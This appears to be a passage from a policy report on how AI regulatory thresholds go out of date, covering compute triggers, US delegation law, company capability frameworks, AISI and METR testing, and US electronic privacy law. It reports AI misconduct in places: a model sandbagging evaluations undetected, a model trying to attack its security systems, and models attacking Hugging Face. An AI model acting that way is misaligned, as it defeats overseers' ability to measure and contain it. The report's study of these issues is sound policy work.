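Such a trigger is most likely to go out of date because smaller companies become able to afford dangerous models. By the estimates used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $36 million in 2026. A company with an annual research budget of $200 million could pay for several and still be far below a threshold of, say, $1 billion. Staff and failed experiments would add a lot to the cost, but the gap between the cost and the threshold grows each year. A spending test therefore needs to be paired with a way to catch an exceptional model from a small developer,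 like the EU's power of designation.

### Measuring the research itself

Some of the worry in 2026 is about what AI models do inside the companies that build them, particularly when they help design their successors. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes measuring how a company divides its computing between research that makes AI more capable and everything else. A slowdown could then take the form of a limit on the share used for that research.

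Under their plan, a company would keep a log of all its computing, measured in hours of AI chip use. Each entry would record, among other things, who ran the job, on what type of chip and when. Research jobs would also carry their code and data. The company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and sort the jobs using both AI and human judgment. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the result.

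In one of their examples, a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers, and 2% for customer use that feeds back into training. Safety classifiers take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. In an example with a slowdown, capabilities research falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%.

The difficult part is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but they concede that a crisp definition is hard to write. A company could also misclassify research or move it to computers outside the log. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but they estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to tell 64% from 20%, but not to enforce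 a 20% limit against a company at 24%.

A limit on the share of computing used for capabilities research would also weaken as companies grew. A firm with 100 units of computing that uses 64% for this research uses 64 units. Under a 20% limit, it could use 64 units again once it had 320 in total. If its computing grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Kumar and Manning assumed for the industry, that would take about ten months. More efficient experiments would let it return to its earlier level of research even sooner. Regulators would also need to limit the absolute amount of computing used and adjust that limit for efficiency, which brings back the difficulty with the 10^26 threshold.

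Another possible measure is the share of research work that AI does. The same logs would help measure this, because Dean and Larsen want each research job to record which AI agent started it. An auditor could count the experiments that agents launched, then interview staff and inspect code changes to find out who chose the experiments and who approved the results. A company could easily distort the count by having an employee click "approve" on every job and reporting that people were still in charge.

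The share also becomes less informative as it rises. Suppose AI does a fraction *q* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *q*) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90% and twenty times at 95%. At 90%, an error of five percentage points could hide a doubling of speed. Kaplan suggests tracking how much AI accelerates research, but that requires estimating how fast the work would have gone without AI. The estimate will get harder to make as fewer people do unaided research to compare with.

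### What Congress can leave to an agency

All these measures need revising, and Congress can delegate that job to an agency only within limits. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dated from 1984, judges accepted any reasonable agency reading of unclear wording in a statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the wording means, though they may consider the agency's view.

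Suppose Congress required developers to test "frontier models" without defining the term, and the Commerce Department interpreted it to mean models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Before 2024, a court would have asked whether that interpretation was reasonable, but now it would ask whether it was the best reading of the statute. A developer whose model used 3 × 10^25 operations could argue, as Sacks does, that the true frontier is far higher. Leaving agencies to interpret vague technical terms has therefore become a risky way to keep a law up to date.

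Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still explicitly delegate the choice to an agency. The Court accepted that a statute can authorise an agency to define a term or fill in details. Judges then check that the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons. A bill could set the initial figure at 10^25 and let the department change it by regulation. The 1997 computer act gave the president a similar power to change the level at which exporters had to notify the government.

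The Constitution also requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the courts have seldom found one missing. The phrase comes from a 1928 case in which the Supreme Court let the president change import duties set by statute to match differences in production costs. In 2025 the Court upheld a telephone subsidy whose size Congress had left to the Federal Communications Commission. It also allowed the Commission to rely on a private company's calculations, because the Commission kept the final decision. An AI law could probably use a private capability index in the same way if an agency approved each new edition.

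Changing what a trigger measures is legally riskier for an agency than changing its number. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could make decisions of great economic and political importance. An agency allowed to revise the 10^25 threshold would have trouble using that power to regulate whole companies or impose a limit on pretraining loss. If Congress wants the agency to have those options, it has to list them in the statute.

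Congress also cannot keep the kind of veto that the European Parliament and the Council have over a delegated act. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision on its own, because a change in the law has to pass both chambers and go to the president. Congress can still require a report and a waiting period, as it did for computers, and pass a law during that period if it objects.

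Companies could also challenge a new AI threshold in court for poor reasoning. Export controls were largely exempt from such review, and GAO's complaints about inadequate justifications had little effect. Judges could insist on the analysis that GAO never got, though this would lengthen delays. They would need to know the threshold's purpose, however. If Congress told an agency to keep the threshold "up to date", the agency could lower it as algorithms improved or raise it as the largest models grew, and someone could sue over either choice by arguing that Congress meant the other.

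## Named dangerous capabilities as triggers

A capability threshold is defined by a dangerous ability, so a model can meet it even if its developer used little compute. Congress had not enacted one by December 2026, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been applying several to their own models for more than two years. Each company publishes its thresholds in a safety framework, a policy that links specific abilities to precautions. The companies have rewritten these frameworks repeatedly, which makes them the best available record of how capability thresholds go out of date.

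### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and while it is still developing one that reaches the Critical threshold.

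A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since an attacker might get past the refusals. If the score reaches a level chosen in advance, staff can order slower checks, such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, then weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

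The test still measures risk indirectly. A score on questions about laboratory work is a proxy for the help a real attacker would get, and that help is a proxy for the risk of an attack.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Before releasing a model that has reached one, the company reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). Anthropic originally grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could keep a model at the second level only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. Otherwise it had to apply the third level, so an unclear test result led to stronger safeguards.

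### Rewording the biological thresholds

In October 2024 Anthropic set a threshold for models that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, which reproduces the text, the company would compare what attackers could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. It would assume the attackers had money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge.

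By April 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the wording of CB-1. Like the old threshold, CB-1 covers help for people with basic technical training, but it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and requires that the weapon have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The old threshold applied to help with producing or deploying a weapon, but CB-1 joins making and deploying with "and", so a company lawyer could argue that a model which helps with only one doesn't qualify.

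The wording of CB-2 changed in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold had referred to a model that assisted moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic described this as a clarification, but a model that made a competent team much faster without being able to replace such specialists would arguably have met the old wording and not the new.

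OpenAI's biological thresholds also became harder to reach. In OpenAI (2023), the first version of its framework, a model was High if it enabled an expert to develop any novel threat, and Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known threat. Since 2025, the thresholds have covered novel threats only at the Critical level, and mainly those that are "highly dangerous". Enabling anyone to create a known threat would now count as High.

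Both companies chose a fixed year as the baseline, which protects the thresholds from one kind of drift. If testers compared each model with whatever was already available, every release might add only a little help, and no single model would ever cross the threshold. But the comparison with a fixed year gets harder to make over time. By 2026 it was difficult to find volunteers whose knowledge and habits hadn't been shaped by AI, and it is hard to recreate the internet as it was in 2021.

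### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks

A model reaches OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions. One concerns zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. In 2023 a model had to be able to develop them "across all software projects" without human help, which no tester could have confirmed. In 2025 OpenAI changed the phrase to "many hardened real-world critical systems", where "hardened" means well protected. This lowered the threshold and made it possible to test. The other condition, which stayed the same, is that the model can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

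In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. In tests led by experts, it had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model publicly two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). It had delayed parts of the work for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task, and at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers.

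The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. The company paused some training for two weeks in the summer and held back certain larger runs for longer. It attributed the pause to the attack on Hugging Face. It restarted one large run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. The threshold led to a delay and heavier precautions, but outsiders have only the company's word that these were sufficient.

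The word "many" is also open to interpretation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports outside tests on real software and hardware, in which Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14% to 17% in each group. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite. A cautious reader of the framework could call this Critical, while a sceptical one could say that most hardened systems still withstood the attacks.

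### Who decides what is on the list

The table shows the main changes to the companies' lists and thresholds.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Starts with cyber, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Adds a threshold for automated AI research |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops persuasion; stops tracking nuclear and radiological threats; gives AI self-improvement its own category |
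| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Rewrites its policy, separating its own commitments from advice to the industry |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds lower warning levels in some areas |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Rewords the threshold for novel weapons |

Persuasion shows how much discretion the companies have. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when the company stopped testing for it. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a medium-risk model but not one whose risk was still high after safeguards, so a high rating might have blocked a product. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.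 It thought society needed to deal with the problem more broadly. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, with harm on a severe scale.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research partly because it couldn't study the danger fully by itself, since the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified. A government could run tests that require this knowledge, which is an argument for keeping the category in a law even if a company has dropped it.

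Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the same revision overall but objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). Under the new text, OpenAI normally retests a fine-tuned or distilled model only if it has reason to expect a significant gain in ability, so staff have to notice the gain before anyone has tested for it.

The companies decided on all these revisions themselves, and no legislature or agency had to agree. OpenAI's leadership decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the board approved changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board's members.

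California's SB 53 has since given the frameworks some legal force, because a large frontier developer must follow the one it publishes and explain any material change within 30 days. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document in May that matches its practices to California's act and the EU's code of practice. But SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds, so in effect California relies on the firms it regulates to update its capability triggers. The firms can do this quickly and are well informed, but they have an obvious interest in the result.

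OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that overall risk would not rise much. This resembles the availability argument for raising the computer export limits in the 1990s. Anthropic made a related change in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

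### When a test can no longer rule out the danger

While models fail easy tests of a dangerous capability, a company can be confident that they would also fail at the real task. Once models pass those tests, the company loses that assurance, but it still doesn't know whether they could do the real task.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards. It had not established that the model had crossed the biological threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. Because Anthropic's policy required a model to be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, this uncertainty was enough to trigger the safeguards.

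Over the next year, the uncertainty about known weapons largely disappeared. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. According to gentic.news, the company later found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and still took protective measures against both dangers. In November, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

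Ruling out CB-2 is difficult because the remaining tests require human participants. Suppose ten teams try a harmless stand-in for a weapons task with a model's help, and all ten fail. If each team's true chance of success is *p*, the probability that all ten fail is (1 − *p*)^10. This drops below 5% only when *p* is more than about 26%, so the experiment can't exclude a success rate of one in four. With three teams, the 26% threshold rises to 63%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 teams, and each might need weeks of laboratory time.

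The tests for CB-2 involve far fewer people. For Mythos 5.1, only three experts gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons. Experts can explain why a model's plan would fail, so their opinions are more informative than a pass or fail result. Still, the conclusion that a model is below the threshold rests on a few judgements.

Cyber tests have saturated too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the training data included information about those flaws, so it built a replacement test from 20 newer flaws. If a statute had used the original ExploitBench as a trigger, every later leading model would have met it.

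### Tests that take months to build

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, a small and weakly defended network. To try to stay ahead of improving models, AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in.

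AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded without human help in every run they completed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the details.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
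| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range to last "a lot longer".

AISI said the result supported OpenAI's view that both models met the Critical threshold. The result is good evidence that they meet the condition about attacking hardened targets with only a general goal, and it matters that this evidence came from outside the company. It does not settle how the models would do against a real organisation, because nobody was defending the network during the test and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were off.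 That is the right way to measure ability, but it means the result is little guide to what members of the public can do with the released product.

The result also came three months after OpenAI rated Astra Critical and released it. If a law had required AISI's confirmation first, the institute would have had to finish its range by August or delay the release.

METR has the same problem measuring automated research. It records how long skilled people take on each of a large set of tasks, then finds a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Public models' horizons now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the figure is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

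Keeping up with that pace takes a lot of skilled work. If METR wanted two people to attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours, it would need 3,200 hours of work. At the current rate, models would go from a horizon of 27 hours to one of 128 hours in about eight months. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take 12,800 hours, more than six years of full-time work for one person.

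The results are also too imprecise for an exact legal threshold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. If the human times were consistently wrong by as much as people normally vary, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could mean anything from about 12 to 62. At the current rate of progress, that error is equivalent to about four months in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a trigger based on the trend would be more dependable than one based on a single model's score.

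Models are further behind on tasks without checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These findings suggest that fully automated research was still some way off in November 2026. But human judges have to score this kind of work, so the scoring is slow and leaves more room for disagreement.

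Models may also hide what they can do. When OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform on purpose in evaluations, the model could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI had to provoke this behaviour, and found Astra better than its predecessor at respecting safety restrictions. Even so, a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model can conceal what it can do.

### Dangers missing from the list

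Lawmakers and companies can only set thresholds for dangers they have thought of. Executive Order 14110 named three dangerous capabilities in October 2023, and automated AI research wasn't one of them. Two years later, SB 53 also left it out of its list of catastrophic risks. California's report of November 2026 recommended letting the state cap recursive self-improvement.

The companies addressed models' ability to do AI research earlier. OpenAI's 2023 framework put it under "model autonomy", together with a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. OpenAI made AI research a separate category only in April 2025. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for AI research, and Anthropic added one in October 2024.

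Naming a dangerous capability still left open which version of it to look for. One of Anthropic's 2024 conditions was that a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it. It also relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too loosely worded to show much.

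OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement measures speed. A model is Critical if, for several months, it lets the company produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI rightly calls this a "lagging indicator", since after three months at that speed the company would already have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate. A model is also Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". That condition could be met earlier, but somebody would have to decide what counts as superhuman.

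METR's latest assessment suggests that AI may have roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. That is well below OpenAI's factor of five, although the two companies may define progress differently. Outsiders can't check the estimate. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator using this trigger would need a legal right to see such evidence, and would probably have to keep some of its reasons secret.

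The thresholds also measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. None of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had met OpenAI's Critical threshold. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved. OpenAI later built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs in one version of the test. Astra, the more capable model, never tried. A trigger based only on the Critical threshold would have applied to Astra but not to Sol, even though Sol was more inclined to break the rules.

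### Capability judgements in Washington

The US government began making its own judgements about what AI models can do in 2026. These judgements played a part in its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and in the preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The White House also has an unpublished framework for evaluating models.

Secrecy makes a threshold harder to evade. Nvidia could design the H20 to fit just below the chip limits because they were public, whereas a developer can't train a model to score just below a threshold it doesn't know. Secrecy also keeps test questions out of training data. But a government can hide the questions and still publish the abilities it is looking for, the level it considers too dangerous, and what happens to a model that reaches that level. Without this information, a developer can't tell before training whether it will be able to sell the model, and nobody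 outside the government can tell whether officials have applied the same standard to two competing companies or changed it between one model and the next.

### Relevance to risk and legal certainty

Capability thresholds stay relevant to the risk as training methods change. Astra would have counted as Critical whether OpenAI had trained it with 10^25 operations or 10^27. The single capability index discussed earlier shares this advantage but does not distinguish skill at biology from skill at poetry.

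Capability thresholds give developers much less legal certainty, because before training a developer can only forecast whether the model will give "significant" help to a novice. In Kaplow's terms, a capability threshold is largely a standard, though it looks like a rule, because the people who interpret the tests supply much of its content. That is tolerable when a company is deciding how to treat its own model, but harder to justify when the state wants to fine somebody for getting the answer wrong.

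A model could also cross the threshold months after release, with no further training, if users find better tools or techniques. OpenAI therefore treats any single evaluation as a lower bound on a model's ability. A law would need to specify when a developer must test again, and what it must do if a model that millions of people already use crosses the threshold.

A common reply is to combine compute and capability triggers, as Heim and Koessler do with their filter. Developers above a compute threshold must run capability tests, and the results determine which safeguards they need. A developer therefore knows in advance that it must test, which removes much of the uncertainty about its duties. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also describes compute as the usual first measure, and recommends setting thresholds with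 a margin of safety because estimates are uncertain.

Combining a compute threshold with a capability test works only if the threshold is low enough to send the relevant models to the test. At 10^26 operations, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would never have been tested. A lower threshold is practical if crossing it triggers only a test. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000 in model usage. Repeating that for the 77 models that Kumar and Manning expected above 10^25 by the end of 2026 would cost around $155,000, plus staff time. Designing a new range every few months is more expensive, and someone has to pay for that however many models are tested.

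Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens when a test is inconclusive, which will be common near the frontier. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias companies towards concluding that a model has not crossed the line, and that intermediate warning levels would make them more cautious. Google DeepMind's lower levels, added in April 2026, are a step in that direction. A law could go further and presume that a model has crossed the threshold unless its developer shows otherwise, as Anthropic's policy did in 2025. Ordinary users would bear some of the burden. OpenAI warned before Astra's launch that its new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

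## Technology-neutral drafting: US electronic privacy law since 1986

Technology-neutral laws describe functions or effects instead of devices, much as a capability threshold describes what an AI model can do. The United States has tested this approach in privacy law since 1986, when Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act to protect email and other computer data. Forty years later, most of the act's main definitions are still in force.

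The act itself fixed an outdated trigger. The 1968 wiretap law protected only messages that contained the sound of a human voice, according to Kerr's *The Next Generation Communications Privacy Act* (2014). In the 1970s a hacker complained that someone had monitored his traffic, and a federal appeals court rejected the complaint, partly because computer data makes no sound. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the new bill, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), quoted Senator Patrick Leahy calling the old law "hopelessly out of date". The drafters tried to allow for later inventions, and Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) says they expected the act to need updating after a decade or two.

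### Email when storage was expensive

In 1986 an email travelled over telephone lines to a computer run by an electronic mail company, where it waited until the recipient dialled in to collect it. If the recipient had no account, the company could print the message and send it by post. The Senate committee noted that companies often kept copies for about three months in case their systems failed.

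One part of the act, the Stored Communications Act, sets out when the government can make a company hand over its customers' data. It applies to two kinds of company. An "electronic communication service" lets users send or receive messages, and a "remote computing service" offers the public computer storage or processing. Hospitals and banks needed remote computing services in 1986 because they often could not afford to do the work on their own machines.

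The act also gave messages less protection after 180 days in storage. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lets the government demand a message that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less "only pursuant to a warrant", which requires probable cause. For older messages, and for files held by a remote computing service, investigators could use a subpoena or a court order that was easier to get than a warrant.

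These distinctions made sense at 1980s storage prices. A gigabyte cost about $85,000 in 1984, so users normally downloaded their messages and the company deleted its copies. A message still on the server after six months had probably been abandoned, and a House committee reasoned that it had become more like an ordinary business record. In 1976, the Supreme Court had ruled that bank customers could not object when their bank gave the government their records. Congress therefore had reason to doubt that the Constitution protected anything a company held for its customers, and even the weaker rules added some protection.

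The 180-day line used a message's age as a proxy for how much its owner still cared about its privacy. The act's definitions of the two kinds of service look more like technology-neutral drafting, because they describe what each service does and name no device, but both have still aged badly.

### What cheap storage and webmail changed

By 2011 a gigabyte of storage cost about five cents, after falling in price by a factor of 1.7 million. Free email accounts in the late 1990s came with about 2 megabytes of space. Gmail offered 15 gigabytes by 2013, and a typical user kept more than 17,000 messages. If someone receives email at a steady rate and keeps all of it for ten years, only about 5% of the archive is less than 180 days old. The 180-day rule, which had once exposed a few forgotten messages, therefore came to expose almost all of a user's email.

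Cheap storage also undermined the rationale for the act's strict rules on intercepting messages in transit. In 1986 an interception could reveal far more than a nearly empty mailbox, so investigators had to meet extra conditions to intercept messages, such as trying not to collect irrelevant conversations. Kerr points out that a mailbox can now reveal years of correspondence, far more than a thirty-day interception. Only three of the 633 wiretap orders that federal investigators obtained in 2012 were solely for electronic communications. In the second half of that year alone, state and federal investigators obtained 1,896 search warrants for Google accounts. Encryption explains some of the difference, because it makes messages harder to read in transit.

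The split between the two kinds of service caused another problem, because one company could now offer email, chat, photo storage and search together. The company's legal status depended on which service each record belonged to, and some records fitted neither category. Search engines, which didn't exist in 1986, don't carry messages between users, and people don't normally use them to store files. Kerr concludes that the act probably doesn't protect search queries, although Google argued in court that it "processes" them and is therefore a remote computing service.

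The table shows what the text of the act requires before the government can obtain different kinds of data, leaving aside the Constitution.

| Data held by a company | Does the act require a warrant? |
|---|---|
| Unopened email, 180 days old or less | Yes |
| Opened email left on the server, 180 days old or less | Courts disagree |
| Email more than 180 days old | No |
| Files in cloud storage | No |
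| Search queries | Probably not covered at all |

Another condition became a problem when companies began making money from their users' data. Under the U.S. Code (2010), a remote computing service qualifies only if it may not access customers' content for anything except providing storage or processing. In 1986 that described a bank's data contractor. Today many services scan content to choose advertisements or recommend posts. In July 2024 a California appeals court ruled on this basis that the act did not stop such platforms from disclosing what their users had written. Pell and Salgado (2024) warned that the ruling would let platforms sell users' communications. California's Supreme Court then agreed to review the ruling.

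### Warshak and Carpenter

Courts fixed part of the problem by applying an older and much more general text, the Fourth Amendment of 1791, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), fraud investigators had used the Stored Communications Act to get thousands of a suspect's emails without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that people can reasonably expect their email to be private, like their letters and phone calls, so the act was unconstitutional where it let the government obtain email without a warrant.

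The suspect gained little, because the court let prosecutors use the emails since the investigators had relied on the statute in good faith. Kerr argues that this exception slowed the law's development. A judge can admit the evidence without deciding whether the search was constitutional, and by 2014 no other federal appeals court had squarely decided the question. An outdated statute can therefore delay its own correction by giving officials a lawful reason to keep following it.

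*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned phone companies' records of which cell towers a phone has used. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's records, containing almost 13,000 location points, under a standard lower than probable cause. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that obtaining seven days or more of these records is a search, for which the government generally needs a warrant. It declined to rule on tracking a phone in real time or demanding a list of every phone that connected to a tower. According to Brookings, lower courts have since disagreed about several kinds of location search.

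The Fourth Amendment, an eighteenth-century text, is general enough that judges could apply it to cell towers, but they were slow to do so. Brookings lists four cases about new technology in which the Supreme Court ruled from almost five to more than nine years after the search. In 2026 the Court took up a 2019 search of location records, but by then the company that supplied them had changed its service and could no longer answer such a warrant in the same way. The amendment also restrains only the government, so it can't replace the parts of the act that stop companies from disclosing data to anyone other than the government.

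### What Congress has and has not changed

Congress has amended the act several times. In 1994 it required investigators to give specific facts before a court could order a company to disclose records such as the addresses on emails. In 2001 it extended the rules on recording dialled numbers to the internet. It has never removed the 180-day threshold, which still appears in Counsel Stack's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, listed as current through Public Law 119-99.

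The act still treats older email differently, though no one strongly defends the distinction. In 2013 a Justice Department official told Congress there was no principled basis for it. In April 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 for the Email Privacy Act, which would have required a warrant for email of any age. *House Report 114-528* shows that the bill would also have broadened the act's limits on disclosure by remote computing services, by deleting the words "to the public". The bill then stalled in the Senate. Civil agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which cannot get criminal warrants, wanted an exemption, and some senators tried to add new surveillance powers.

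*Warshak* may have made the delay easier to tolerate. Large email companies began to insist on a warrant for all content, so the 180-day line did much less harm and Congress had less reason to act. The remaining harm fell on people whose email company didn't insist on one.

In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) propose a single warrant rule for all content, regardless of a message's age or the type of service. This trigger would be more neutral than those of 1986, but it would still depend on the line between a message's content and data about it, such as who wrote to whom and when. Kerr notes that computers have made such data much more revealing. Pell and Salgado would also redefine "processing services" to fit modern systems, and that definition could go out of date too.

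### "Similar audio visual materials"

Congress took a different approach in the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which bars a "video tape service provider" from disclosing what its customers watch. The Act was a response to a Washington newspaper's story based on a list of 146 videos that the Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork had rented (Mark, 2026, *Does a video store privacy law apply online?*). The term is dated, but its definition covers anyone in the business of renting, selling or delivering video cassettes "or similar audio visual materials".

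In 2012 a federal court in California held that those last words covered the streaming service Hulu, reasoning that Congress had cared about the privacy of what people watched, regardless of the medium. The Audio Home Recording Act, described earlier, had no such phrase and did not cover an early MP3 player. Congress also amended the video law in 2012, in what EPIC's *SCOTUS to Hear Case Over Proper Scope of the Video Privacy Protection Act* (2026) calls the "Netflix Amendment". The amendment let customers agree to disclosure online but did not change the definition of a provider.

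The law then reached businesses that nobody had in mind in 1988. Many news and sports websites show videos and carry a tracking pixel, code that tells Facebook's owner, Meta, which pages a person visits. Customers began to sue these websites as video tape service providers. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court to Decide if Newsletter Subscribers are VPPA "Consumers"* (2026) says three questions have dominated the lawsuits of the past five years, including which businesses count as providers and whether cookie data counts as "personally identifiable information". Federal appeals courts have disagreed about the cookie data. Several ask whether an ordinary person could use it to identify the viewer, while one asks whether the company could foresee that the recipient would do so.

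Courts disagree about who counts as a "consumer". The law protects any "subscriber of goods or services" from a provider. Michael Salazar subscribed to a free email newsletter from 247Sports, a website then owned by Paramount, and watched videos there. He says the site's pixel disclosed to Meta which videos he watched. Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to Take on Definition of Consumer Under VPPA* explains that the appeals court ruled against him because he had subscribed to a newsletter, not to audiovisual material. A different appeals court had already ruled for him on the same point in a similar case against the National Basketball Association.

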